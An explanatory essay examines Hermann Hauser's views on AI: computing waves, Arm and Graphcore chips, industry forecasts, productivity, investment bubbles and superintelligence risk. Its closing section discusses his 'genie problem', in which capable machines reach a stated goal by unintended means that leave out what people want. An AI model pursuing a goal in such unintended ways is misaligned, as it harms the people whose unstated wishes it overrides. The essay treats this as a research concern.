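# Hermann Hauser on the promise and risks of artificial intelligence

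## Who is Hermann Hauser, and why does he call AI a new wave of computing?

Hermann Hauser is an Austrian-born physicist, entrepreneur and investor based in Cambridge, England. In 1978 he co-founded Acorn Computers, a British maker of home and school computers. Two Acorn engineers, Sophie Wilson and Steve Furber, designed the company's own processor, the ARM, which first ran in 1985. In 1990 Acorn, Apple and the chip maker VLSI Technology set up a separate firm, now called Arm, to develop it further. The press often calls Hauser Arm's co-founder, and he calls it "my company", but the chip itself was Wilson's and Furber's work. (He later opposed a proposed sale of Arm to Nvidia, the subject of a podcast interview with PC Pro.)

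Hauser has invested in technology companies since 1997 through Amadeus Capital Partners, which he co-founded. He discusses several AI firms in his talks. He was an investor in Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer, and he describes PROWLER.io, a Cambridge company that worked on automated decisions, as one that "we" founded. His 2019 slides use images from Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, though the slides alone don't show that he had a stake in it. When he praises a particular AI technology, it is worth checking whether he had a financial interest in it.

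### The six waves

A wave, in Hauser's usage, is a period in which one kind of computer dominates. He set out the scheme in a 2013 keynote at a Microsoft Research summit on machine learning, which Knies (2013), in *The Sixth Wave Is upon Us*, wrote up. Hauser began with EDSAC, a prototype that Maurice Wilkes built at Cambridge in the 1940s, and called it the "0th wave". Then came six more:

1. The mainframe, a room-sized machine that a whole organisation shared.
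2. The minicomputer, cheap enough for one department or laboratory.
3. The workstation, a powerful desktop machine for a single engineer or scientist.
4. The personal computer.
5. The smartphone combined with the cloud, meaning computing and storage in remote data centres.
6. Ubiquitous computing and machine learning: computers inside everyday objects, running software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules that someone wrote out.

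Hauser argued that each wave brought many more devices at a lower price. By the fifth, phone companies were giving handsets away with a contract, and a price can't easily fall below zero. He got round this by arguing that in the sixth wave nobody pays for the computer separately. People buy a car, a thermostat or a pair of glasses that they wanted anyway, with a computer inside.

So in 2013 AI was only half of the wave Hauser described. The other half was sensors and gadgets, and it has aged less well. The Register's *Acorn founder* covered a talk that May in which his example of an unobtrusive computer was Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display. Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. His other example, Google's driverless car, has lasted better.

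Hauser came to give the machine-learning half more weight. In an interview for *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the yearbook of the Alpbach technology symposium in Austria, edited by Androsch, Knoll and Plimon (2018), he compared AI with electricity and called it the most powerful tool that people had ever invented. He expected every sector of the economy to use it. He considered blockchain (shared digital ledgers) and synthetic biology similarly important.

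### The rule about dominant firms

The waves matter to Hauser because he concludes from them that the firms that dominate one wave miss the next. He also told the May 2013 audience that a new wave does not coexist with the old one for long. eCampus News' *Hauser's sixth wave will see computers learn faster* (2013) quoted him as calling the changeover "quite a violent event". He was referring to the fight between Arm and Intel, the American company whose processors ran most personal computers.

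For years he assumed that the rule held only for computing. In the 2018 interview he extended it to every industry, on two conditions. There has to be a disruptive new technology, and it has to come with a new business model. (He went on to apply this to carmakers.)

Hauser used Arm's competition with Intel as an example. Arm's processor used little power, which suits battery-powered devices. It was also an early RISC ("reduced instruction set computer") chip, with a smaller set of simpler instructions than older designs.

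Arm sold only licences to use its chip designs, while Intel designed chips, made them in its own factories and sold them. A licensee paid a fee of a few per cent of a chip's price, far less than the cost of developing its own architecture, and avoided the risk that the design would fail. Hauser said Arm had 500 licensees and a 95 per cent share of smartphones. In his view, Intel could not respond because phone makers wanted licences and Intel sold chips.

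Hauser's April 2019 slide deck, *The Digital Brain*, compares the business models of Intel and Arm. Intel designs and manufactures its chips and sells them to Dell and HP. Arm only does the design, and its customers include Samsung and Apple. For manufacturing, the Arm column lists TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chip maker, "+450".

The story is right in outline, but Hauser overstates it in places. He said in 2018 that Arm had squeezed Intel out of microprocessors completely. Arm had beaten Intel in phones, but his own slide a year later shows Intel supplying Dell and HP. Nor do all phone makers want licences. Many buy finished chips from Qualcomm or MediaTek, which hold the Arm licences. Hauser also liked to say that Arm sold 20 times as many processors as Intel, but it was Arm's licensees that sold them. If Arm received 3 per cent of the price of each chip, 20 times the units would bring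 in only 60 per cent of Intel's revenue even if the chips cost as much as Intel's, and most cost far less.

### How the 2013 forecast turned out

Hauser told the May 2013 audience that Arm was "going to win this one" against Intel. He was right about phones and, more slowly, about much else. By 2023 more than 99 per cent of smartphones used Arm's designs or technology, according to TechCentral, and Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, was aiming for half the market in cloud data centres, which Intel had long dominated. Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Mac computers with its own Arm-based ones in 2020. In September 2024 Fortune carried a report that Arm had tried to buy part of a struggling Intel and that Intel had refused.

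The Register's headline predicted that the sixth wave would wash Apple away, but Hauser's quoted words were more general. He said Steve Jobs had brilliantly and unexpectedly made the phone the leading computing device, but "the incumbent always misses the next wave". Apple was worth around $400 billion at the time and passed $3 trillion a decade later. Hauser gave no date, so the forecast could still prove right about Apple. But he expected the old wave to go quickly, and in 2026 people mostly use AI through phones and laptops, the devices of the fourth and fifth waves.

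A deeper problem with the rule is that its result depends on how the waves are defined. Hauser's fifth wave includes both the smartphone and the cloud. His standard example of a company that missed it is Microsoft, which failed in phones but built one of the largest cloud businesses in the world. Google did well in both, so by the rule it should have missed the sixth wave. Yet in the same 2018 interview, Hauser named Google's DeepMind as one of the most active AI laboratories anywhere, and said that the big American technology companies now had so much money that they could operate like universities. That wealth seems like a reason for the rule to stop working, though he didn't draw that conclusion.

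In March 2026 Arm began selling its own chips for the first time, which Stratechery's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips* called a dramatic shift in its business model. In Arm's (2026) transcript of the launch, a reporter asked whether the company was now competing with its own customers. Hauser argues that Intel lost because it could not change its business model, and Arm's shift is a test of that explanation because Arm is now the dominant firm.

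### Teaching instead of programming

Hauser told the Alpbach interviewer that in the late 1970s he nearly wrote his dissertation on AI instead of physics, because he badly wanted to help write a program that would be world chess champion. The developers expected to finish by that autumn, but it took another 20 years.

In between, Hauser said, following the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, computers became more powerful, algorithms somewhat better and, most important, datasets very large. Large datasets matter because a machine-learning system learns from examples, whereas an ordinary program applies rules that a programmer wrote. The system begins with a great many adjustable numbers. It makes a guess about an example, compares the guess with the right answer, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It needs many examples to repeat this until its guesses are good.

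Hauser illustrates this with a story about the iPhone. People in Glasgow complained to Apple that its voice assistant, Siri, could not recognize their accent, and Apple told them to wait a few weeks. Every time a Glaswegian tried Siri, the phone sent the speech to Apple. Siri would recognize the accent once Apple had enough of their speech to train it on.

He drew a more philosophical lesson in an October 2017 lecture in London, described in SCI's *Dr Hermann Hauser delivers machine learning lecture* (2017). He argued that conventional computing has "seduced us" into describing the world in statements that are either true or false. For example, all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, so Socrates will die. Machine learning uses probabilities instead. Even human mortality gets a probability slightly below 100%, since someone might one day find a way to extend life indefinitely. Someone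 still has to give such a system a goal, which raises Hauser's "genie problem", the danger of wishing for the wrong thing.

His guess about the next step was less successful. He said that by 2018 deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks of adjustable numbers, had "essentially" solved the problems of sorting things into classes and estimating quantities. But he defined intelligence as "knowing what to do next", and for that he looked to Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. PROWLER.io was building on them, and its sample problem was where an empty taxi should drive to find its next passenger. He listed which word to say next among the decisions still to be mastered. Deep learning, which he expected to be superseded, turned out to do this in large language models, which are trained to predict the next word.

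### Brains and chips

Hauser's argument that AI needs its own kind of processor starts from a comparison between the brain and the computer. He gave figures in the 2017 lecture and again in the 2019 slides. (FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second: a teraFLOPS is a trillion of them, a petaFLOPS a thousand trillion and an exaFLOPS a million trillion.)

| | Brain | Computer, 2017 lecture | Computer, 2019 slides |
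|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one unit | Neuron, 20 microns | Transistor, 20 nanometres | Transistor, 20 nanometres |
| Speed of one unit | About 1 kilohertz | Gigahertz range | 1 gigahertz |
| Number of units | 100 billion | About 10 billion on the largest chips | 10 billion |
| Connections | 1,000–10,000 per neuron (2017); 100 trillion in all (2019) | No figure | 1 billion internet hosts, 20 billion connected devices |
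| Processing power | 10 petaFLOPS to 1 exaFLOPS (2019) | No figure | 125 teraFLOPS |
| Power | 20 watts (2019) | Brain 1,000 times better per unit of energy | 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's |
| Memory on Graphcore's chip | | 650 megabytes | 350 megabytes |

A transistor is a thousand times smaller than a neuron and a million times faster. In 2017 Hauser said that the brain had the advantage in number of units and in energy, and that its "real secret" was the connections.

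The two sets of figures differ on energy, and the 2019 ones are inconsistent with each other. If a computer needs 200 kilowatts to deliver 125 teraFLOPS, then the brain, on Hauser's own range, does between 800,000 and 80 million times more work per watt, far above the 1,000 times he gave in 2017. The slide probably combines figures for two different machines. It is labelled with the name of Graphcore's chip, and 125 teraFLOPS is about what Graphcore advertised for a single chip, which ran at 120 watts according to Carr (2019), a profile of the company on Graphcore's website. With 120 watts in place of 200 kilowatts, the brain's advantage is between about 500 and 50,000 times, a range that includes the 2017 figure.

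Nvidia's more recent B200 chip, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, so the chip now exceeds the brain in number of units too. It draws about 1,000 watts and performs a little over 2 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, which is within a factor of five of Hauser's lower estimate for the brain. At that estimate, the brain is still roughly 200 times more energy-efficient. Comparing the number of transistors and neurons is not very informative, because a transistor is a switch, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others. Hauser's remark about connections is a better guide.

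### The case for a new processor

Hauser then argued that engineers can no longer make a single processor much faster than about 3 gigahertz, so the only way forward is to have many processors work at once, as neurons do. Machine learning suits this because each processor can work on its own piece of a large dataset. Calculations that stay on the chip also run 10 to 100 times faster than those that fetch data from outside it. He concluded that the ideal AI chip has a great many small processors with plenty of memory right beside them.

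The conclusion is reasonable, though Hauser's explanation of the speed limit is weak. He said that Moore's law had finished and blamed the speed of light. But Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, which has kept rising. Light travels 10 centimetres in one tick of a 3-gigahertz clock, about four times the width of the inch-wide chip on his slides. Signals in a chip's wiring are slower, so distance does matter somewhat, but heat is the larger obstacle. Transistors used to need less power as they shrank, a pattern called Dennard scaling, but that stopped. Graphcore's founders, Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles, talked about this problem.

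The graphics processing unit, or GPU, already had many processors side by side. Engineers designed it to draw images, which means doing the same small calculation for millions of dots at once. Training a neural network also consists of small calculations repeated in bulk, so GPUs became the main hardware for AI. Hauser's slides include a page from a Graphcore presentation that presents this as a happy accident. On that page, the ordinary processor was for office software, the GPU was for graphics, and only Graphcore's "intelligence processing unit", or IPU, was for intelligence. The page, a sales pitch from a company Hauser had invested in, calls the IPU "the future of all computing".

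Hauser also contributed to the company's origins. In 2011 and 2012 he organised symposia in Cambridge on the social effects of advanced computing. Carr recounts that around that time Knowles suggested to an academic named Young that AI software might not need such exact arithmetic. Young's students found that they were using 64 bits for each calculation when 8 would be enough. Less exact calculations take less energy, so the chip can do more of them.

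The IPU, which Graphcore first manufactured in 2018, had 1,216 processor cores and almost 24 billion transistors. Hauser spoke of 7,000 processors in both 2017 and 2019, most likely counting the programs the chip could run at once. Carr gives about 5 million cores and nearly 30 million simultaneous programs for a large installation, or about six programs per core. At that rate, 1,216 cores could run about 7,300 programs.

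### Graphcore and after

Hauser twice ranked Graphcore's IPU as the third new architecture in computing history, but his two lists differed. According to SCI's report of the 2017 lecture, AI required a new architecture for "only the third such occasion in history", after the move to RISC in the 1980s, which produced the ARM, and then the GPU. Two years later he told Carr that such a thing had "only happened three times", but he put the central processing unit of the 1970s first and left out RISC. The IPU is fourth if the lists are combined. By the time he spoke to Carr, Google had also made its own machine-learning chips, which neither list includes.

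Investors shared his enthusiasm at first, and by late 2018 a group including BMW, Microsoft and Samsung valued Graphcore at $1.7 billion. Hauser thought each driverless car might need two IPUs. Graphcore expected $50 million in revenue for 2019. In 2022 it took in $2.7 million and lost $204 million before tax, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*. In 2023, US export controls forced it out of China.

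In July 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank, which also controls Arm, bought all of Graphcore. The company kept its name and its Bristol headquarters, according to its lawyers' announcement, Orrick's *UK AI Chip Designer Graphcore Acquired by SoftBank Group* (2024). The parties did not disclose the price, but press reports collected in Silicon Republic's *SoftBank acquires UK chipmaker Graphcore to focus on AI* (2024) put it between $500 million and $600 million. Even the upper figure is about a fifth of the $2.8 billion at which investors had once valued the company, and less than the nearly $700 million they had invested, as Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) noted.

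A low sale price doesn't prove that the design was bad. Alan Priestley, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had warned in Carr's profile that customers might choose "good enough" over "brilliant", and Nvidia was already making its GPUs less exact, much as Graphcore had done with its own chips. Part of Hauser's technical argument was sound, and Nvidia adopted it, contrary to his rule that dominant firms don't do this. But his two conditions might have given him reason to doubt Graphcore, which had a new technology and an old business model. Toon planned to give customers the "recipe" for the computer and sell them the chips as ingredients.

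Hauser returned to the subject in August 2026, on CNBC's podcast *The Tech Download*. According to The Next Web's *Arm's co-founder says AI will create more value than any revolution*, he said that AI is expensive to run, its chips are hard to cool and memory costs a lot. He pointed to in-memory computing and photonic computing as remedies. The first does the arithmetic inside the memory, so the data doesn't have to travel to a processor and back. The second uses light instead of electrical signals. Both would save the energy now used to move data, and he thought they could matter as much as the advances that had let Arm challenge the established chip makers. Nvidia has spent $6.5 billion on photonics companies in three months, to replace copper with light inside data centres.

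He added that he had never expected "a very fundamental change in the computer architecture as a result of AI". Taken at face value, this 2026 remark contradicts what he said while Graphcore was raising money. He told a London audience in 2017 that AI required a new architecture, and two years later he called Graphcore's chip "one of the great new architectures of the world". Perhaps he now reserves "fundamental" for designs that no longer move data between processor and memory, or that don't use electrical signals. Graphcore's chip, the IPU, only shortened the distance data had to travel, but it was meant to solve the same problem. Knowles had called moving data "very energy expensive" and set out to intermingle the chip's logic with its memory.

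## What does he expect AI to do to industries, productivity and jobs?

In his 2018 interview for Androsch and colleagues, Hauser compared AI with electricity, mainly because it is such a general tool. Online shops were already selling more because software recommended products to their customers, and better speech recognition had created a market for smart speakers.

The comparison with electricity is a good one, but it suggests a slower timetable than Hauser's. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. The economist Paul David argued in 1990 that owners had to rebuild their factories before they saw these gains. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and the machines stood in rows along them. Replacing the engine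 with a big electric motor saved a little money. Owners gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.

Hauser said in 2018 that industry had not yet deployed AI widely. But he also said that information technology normally works if the team is good, perhaps a year or two later than people expect. That may be true of getting a product to work, but the two forecasts he put dates on, about cars and health care, also required whole industries to reorganise.

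### Knowing what to do next

Hauser defined intelligence as "knowing what to do next", and by that definition the AI of 2018 still fell short, although it could classify things well. He mentioned a project with Swarovski, the Austrian binocular maker, to display the name of the bird you are looking at, and said it worked wonderfully. But identifying a bird is not the same as deciding what to do about it. He said people make decisions at every moment, down to the next sound they produce, and he expected computers to learn to make such decisions next.

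He said that PROWLER.io's problem of where to send an empty taxi needs three methods, and that the company was the first to combine them:

- Probabilistic modelling estimates the chance of finding a passenger in each place, and how far to trust that estimate. A station and a stadium might both offer a 60 per cent chance, but with thousands of past trips behind the first figure and five behind the second.
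- Reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, and takes later rewards into account as well as the next one. A £30 fare to a distant village can be worse than a £15 fare across town if the taxi has to drive back empty.
- Multi-agent decision-making allows for the other taxis. If ten people are waiting at the station and thirty empty taxis run the same software, most of them should go somewhere else.

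This is a sensible way to break down the taxi problem. As a guide to where AI was heading, it was about half right.

A large language model chooses its next word by classification, the task Hauser had set aside as solved. It gives each of perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments a probability of coming next. To do this well for any text, it has to learn a great deal about grammar, facts and how people argue. So the skill Hauser was waiting for came from doing classification on a much larger scale.

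Reinforcement learning did turn out to matter. AI companies use it after the first stage of training to reward answers that people prefer or that pass a test, and to teach models to carry out long tasks step by step. That is close to what Hauser meant by knowing what to do next. But the companies apply it to deep networks, whereas PROWLER.io used Gaussian processes, which in their standard form cope badly with large datasets because ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. Approximations help, and the method remains very good where data are scarce and expensive. PROWLER.io renamed itself Secondmind in 2020 and ended up in that kind of market, selling software that helps car engineers find good designs with fewer tests.

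### The carmakers

Hauser thought self-driving cars would turn the whole car industry upside down, and he put a number on it. Of the ten largest carmakers in the world, he said in 2018, three to five would no longer exist in ten years. (The word "ten" is in the German text of the interview, but the English translation printed beside it leaves it out.)

His first reason was that people would need fewer cars, and he cited a prediction of 80 per cent fewer in some cities. His second, which he considered more important, was that the buyers would change. His son, who lived in London, didn't want a driving licence and was happy with the Underground and an occasional Uber. Someone who spends €20,000 or €30,000 on a car thinks hard about its looks, horsepower and fuel consumption, but choosing a taxi is a €10 decision that depends on how soon it will come, what it costs and whether it is comfortable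 enough. The taxi company would then buy cars in bulk from whoever sold them most cheaply, and power in the industry would pass from manufacturers to service firms.

Here he applies his rule about dominant firms to carmakers, comparing them to Intel, though he admitted it wasn't clear whether the same thing would happen to them. They understood the danger, and some had started their own taxi services. But he said a carmaker's taxi service would presumably have to use that company's cars, while an independent service could choose among manufacturers.

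The first reason is weaker than it looks, because 80 per cent fewer cars on the road need not mean 80 per cent fewer sales. Suppose five private cars each cover 10,000 miles a year and last 15 years. A shared taxi that replaces all five covers 50,000 miles a year, so if it also wears out after 150,000 miles, it lasts three years. Over 15 years the taxi company buys five taxis, as many cars as the private owners would have bought. Real cars also deteriorate with age, so sales might fall somewhat or even rise, depending on how well a taxi stands up to constant use. The argument about who buys the cars doesn't depend on how many are sold.

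The forecast runs until 2028. Counting Renault and Nissan separately, the ten largest carmakers when he spoke were Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai-Kia, General Motors, Ford, Nissan, Honda, Fiat Chrysler, Renault and PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën. Fiat Chrysler and PSA merged in 2021 to form Stellantis, which still sells cars under their old brands. That counts as one disappearance, or two if you consider both old companies gone. Honda and Nissan also discussed a merger but gave up in February 2025. Three disappearances by 2028 are still possible, but five in the two years left would be remarkable.

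The Stellantis merger was mostly about sharing the cost of developing new cars and had little to do with self-driving taxis. Still, where driverless taxis operate, the business has developed roughly as Hauser described. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has bought cars from Jaguar and the Chinese group Geely, and has arranged to add Hyundai's. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its driverless-taxi service, and stopped funding it in December 2024. But the change has been slower than Hauser predicted. Waymo had about 2,500 taxis in late 2025, while the world's factories make around 90 million vehicles a year.

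The carmakers' most urgent problem has been Chinese competition. BYD sold about 4.3 million vehicles in 2024, which put it among the ten largest carmakers. Hauser was right that cheap electric cars would be a threat. But he also says that a dominant industry falls to a new technology that comes with a new business model. BYD makes cars, along with their batteries and many of their chips, and sells them to drivers, which is more like Henry Ford's business model than a new one.

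### Health care

The date for the second forecast has already passed. In his slides of April 2019, Hauser put American health spending at $3 trillion, with 70 per cent going on treating ill people and 30 per cent on keeping people healthy. The split was "expected to change to 50:50 in 5 yrs", or by 2024. The slide gives no source for either the forecast or the 70:30 split.

Another slide sets out how he thought machine learning would change the drug industry:

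| | Today (2019) | With machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Patient | Healthy person |
| Provider | Doctor or hospital | E-health |
| Supplier | Drug company | Personalised advice |
| Components | Drugs | Data |

He had explained the mechanism the year before. Sensors would measure one or two dozen basic quantities, such as blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate, every few seconds around the clock. These would give each person a baseline, which he called a "health vector". When the readings strayed too far from it, the system would respond, for instance by telling the person they had had enough chocolate or alcohol. By combining the readings with genetic data, the system could also warn people about a disease long before they developed it and suggest changes to their diet or habits.

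Hauser headed the spending slide "Trillion $ Opportunity". On his figures, raising the share of the $3 trillion spent on keeping people healthy from 30 to 50 per cent would shift $600 billion a year and bring that spending to $1.5 trillion. At CogX, a London technology conference, he similarly called health "the only trillion dollar opportunity" for AI, according to EM360Tech's undated report *‘The godfather of venture capital’ says intelligent machines will ‘end human evolution’*. He also said that gene therapies would be AI's most valuable use, according to the same report. That seems inconsistent with the slides, since gene therapies mostly treat people who are already ill, and in 2018 he had said that the future of health care did not lie in developing drugs.

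The spending did not move to 50:50. The United States spent about $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, and 31 per cent of that went to hospitals alone. Even Hauser's starting point is hard to match with official statistics, in which prevention has a single-digit share. He may have been counting check-ups, or long-term drugs that prevent heart attacks, but then the split depends heavily on how spending is classified.

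People did buy the sensors, and millions now wear watches that track their pulse and sleep, but health advice is hard to follow. The biggest recent change in preventing illness has probably come from the new weight-loss injections, which make people want less chocolate. Drug companies sell them, and one of them, Eli Lilly, reached a market value of $1 trillion in November 2025. There was a trillion-dollar opportunity in health, but it went to a supplier from the left-hand column of Hauser's table.

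### ChatGPT and productivity

Hauser took up large language models soon after ChatGPT made them famous. On 6 September 2023 he gave a talk called *The Impact of LLMs on the Circular Economy and Beyond* at an event on the circular economy (reusing materials instead of throwing them away) held by the Munich conference organiser DLD (2023). In a short extract on his DLD profile page, *Hermann Hauser*, he marvels that the technology went from nothing to 100 million users in two months. ChatGPT spread more easily than electricity because it was free and nobody had to wire a house to try it, but trying a tool is a much smaller step than reorganising a business around it.

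He was more explicit about the economics in DLD's *AI Trends to Watch in 2024*, where he called AI the first technology that raises productivity "in pretty much anything that you want to do". He described productivity as the "one magic parameter" that makes everybody better off without having to pay more. Electricity arguably raised productivity as broadly before AI, as his own comparison in 2018 implied.

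The part about everybody needs more argument than he gave. Productivity is output per hour of work. If a firm's staff produce 10 per cent more per hour, the firm can raise wages, cut prices, keep the extra profit or produce the same amount with fewer people. A country can hardly grow rich without rising productivity, but who gains depends on which of these its firms choose. A brief search in English and German found no statement by Hauser on what AI will do to jobs.

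In 2018, an interviewer asked Hauser whether strict data-protection rules might bring on another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding dry up. He didn't think so, because the productivity gains were very large.

The evidence so far supports real gains, but mostly smaller ones than that suggests. DLD's article follows his remarks with an example from Ana Paula Assis of IBM, who said that an internal chatbot for personnel questions, along with other automation, had saved more than 12,000 hours in about three years. That is about 4,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees at a company with more than 250,000. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond provide stronger evidence in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15 per cent, with the largest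 gains among beginners. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to chatbots. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, and their pay and hours barely changed.

Both studies used data from 2024 or earlier, when models were far weaker than those of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how large the gains will eventually be. They may help explain why a large gain on one task can become a small one across a whole job. If AI halves the time for a task that fills a tenth of someone's week, it saves 5 per cent of the week.

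### The "rollercoaster"

By August 2026 Hauser had gone beyond the comparison with electricity. He told CNBC's podcast, as quoted by The Next Web, that AI would "create more value than probably any other technology revolution" so far. He also said it would be a "rollercoaster" and some valuations had "clearly gotten ahead of themselves".

These views are consistent. A technology can be worth a great deal to the world while its investors lose money, because they paid too much or because competition passed the benefits on to customers. This happened to British railway investors in the 1840s. Hauser had noticed the enthusiasm for AI by 2018, when he said that everyone was investing in it and that every business plan he received had an AI section.

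The risk he named in 2026 was circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company, and the AI company spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in profit before other costs. It now owns the shares but has $3 billion less cash, because the $10 billion it received for the chips was its own money.

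That can be a good deal. If the AI company's customers pay enough for its services, its shares hold their value and it can buy its next chips with that income. If they don't, the chipmaker loses both its buyer and money on the shares. The chipmaker's own shareholders may lose even more. If they value it at 20 times its profit, they have added $140 billion to its market value because of a sale it funded itself.

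Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in September 2025. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI built data centres using Nvidia's chips. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June 2026 that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the crisis of 2008. Hauser did not go that far, but he also did not agree with SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, who had told shareholders that month that calling AI a bubble was an insult. The worry persisted in November, when Euronews' *AI bubble and financial crisis fears in focus* (2026) reported from the last day of the Web Summit technology conference.

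Hauser expects OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, to survive a reset because they have large reserves of capital. This implies that others are more vulnerable, perhaps smaller companies or the lenders who finance data centres.

But how long a reserve lasts depends on what a company has promised to spend. An AI company with $50 billion in the bank, $30 billion a year in revenue and $40 billion a year in costs can carry on for five years. If it has signed contracts for computing power that raise its costs to $80 billion a year, expecting revenue to grow just as fast, and revenue stays flat, the same reserve lasts one year. The company would then have to raise more money just when investors had lost confidence. Real commitments are large enough for this to matter. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had commitments of about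 $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at around $20 billion a year.

The large AI companies are also the customers in the circular deals that worry Hauser, so part of their capital may come from those deals. They would lose a source of money if chipmakers stopped investing, and the chipmakers would have less to invest if the AI companies stopped ordering.

He could still be right. Some contracts can be renegotiated, a supplier may prefer a smaller order to a bankrupt customer, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is attractive to rescuers and buyers. Amazon lost more than 90 per cent of its market value after the dot-com boom and later became one of the largest companies in the world. But anyone who bought its shares at the peak in 1999 waited about a decade to get their money back.

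## What does he fear from machines more intelligent than people?

Hauser mainly worries that very capable machines will do what people ask, and that people will ask for the wrong thing. He called this the genie problem in 2017, and in several talks up to 2019 he returned to the question of what goals to give machines. He worries less that machines will turn against people.

### The warnings up to 2019

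Some of these talks grew out of his connection with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012. Hauser has been one of its advisers, along with Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

On 25 September 2015, Hauser joined a panel in a Cambridge concert hall with Price, the psychologist Lucy Cheke and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. According to the listing by CRASSH (2015), a humanities research centre at the university, they were to discuss whether "our children" would share the planet with non-biological intelligences. CSER's *A Conversation on the Future of Intelligence* includes the same questions but not Hauser's answers.

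The programme in CSER's *Rustat Conferences* lists Hauser for the session "From Artificial Intelligence to Superintelligence" at an invitation-only conference in June 2016. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Machine superintelligence and humanity* reported that Hassabis and Tallinn also attended. *Trust the anthropologist to talk about humans at a conference* (2016), a participant's blog post from the next day, says the meeting was held under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This makes it hard to find out what Hauser said.

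Hauser gave another talk in 2016, *The Evolution of Innovation*, to doctoral students at a Microsoft summer school in Cambridge. It began with the wheel and ended with machine learning. According to the abstract, faster progress made it necessary to deal with ethical questions early "in an expected era of Superintelligences". So he expected superintelligence, though the abstract gives no date.

At one of the Pioneers festivals, a series of technology conferences in Vienna, Hauser reportedly cited a survey of experts about superintelligence by 2050 and urged people to join the debate before it was "too late". It isn't certain which survey he meant. The best-known one of the period was by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who surveyed several groups of AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 and got about 170 replies. The median respondent saw a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, meaning machines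 that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The median estimate for superintelligence following within two years of that was 10 per cent, and within thirty years 75 per cent. If this was Hauser's survey, its respondents thought superintelligence more likely to come after 2050 than before. They also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. Fewer than a third of the people invited had answered, and some of the groups came from conferences on human-level AI, so the respondents probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did.

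According to SCI's report of his October 2017 lecture, Hauser said that we want to give machines human goals but that "it is not clear how we do that". He thought this might be one of the biggest problems of the next few decades.

In May 2018 he gave a keynote back in Vienna that compared people's brains, eyes and legs with their artificial counterparts. According to Munich Startup's *Machine learning is the most powerful thing mankind has ever developed*, he called intelligent machines a new "species" that would radically change our lives in five to ten years. His timing was reasonable, since ChatGPT came out four and a half years later. He also called the machines a partner and said humanity still had to decide on the partnership's goals. The abstract of Hauser's *Intelligent machines*, a talk in Cambridge the same year, also mentions "the alignment of goals between humans and machines".

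At the CogX conference in London, Hauser said that "evolution is coming to an end" and that people must learn to "co-evolve" with intelligent machines. EM360Tech's report of the talk is undated, but it mentions worries about GDPR, the European data-protection law that took effect in May 2018, so he probably spoke in 2018 or 2019. His quoted words don't go as far as the report's headline, which has machines ending *human* evolution and sounds like extinction. His slides from April 2019 present brains and eyes as products of evolution and computers and cameras as products of design, so he probably meant that design is overtaking evolution as the source of new kinds of intelligence.

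Taken literally, the remark is wrong, because humans keep evolving as long as inherited traits affect how many children people have. "Co-evolve" is also imprecise. In biology it means that two species shape each other over many generations, as flowers and bees have done. AI companies release new models every few months, while a human generation takes 25 years or more, so people would have to adapt through laws, schools and habits. The 2019 slides end with the question "How to co-evolve with them?" and don't include an answer.

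A brief news search found no statement by Hauser on superintelligence or human extinction since 2022. Press coverage of his August 2026 podcast interview is about the value AI will create, AI's running costs and overpriced companies. He may have said more in talks that nobody reported, so this doesn't mean he changed his mind.

### The genie problem

Hauser's argument begins with the change from programming computers to teaching them. Nobody writes out what a taught machine should do in each case, so people have to give it a goal.

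A machine's goal has to cover everything people care about, and people tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Hauser said that "we're actually very bad at wishing for the right thing". An essay from the University of Cambridge on living with AI gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without considering that this would include his food.

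A capable machine makes this worse, because it finds ways to reach the goal that nobody had in mind. One of Hauser's 2019 slides is about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and lists move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo played a move that hardly any professional would have played, and won the game. DeepMind was delighted because it wanted AlphaGo to win, but such inventiveness is less welcome when the goal leaves out something people want.

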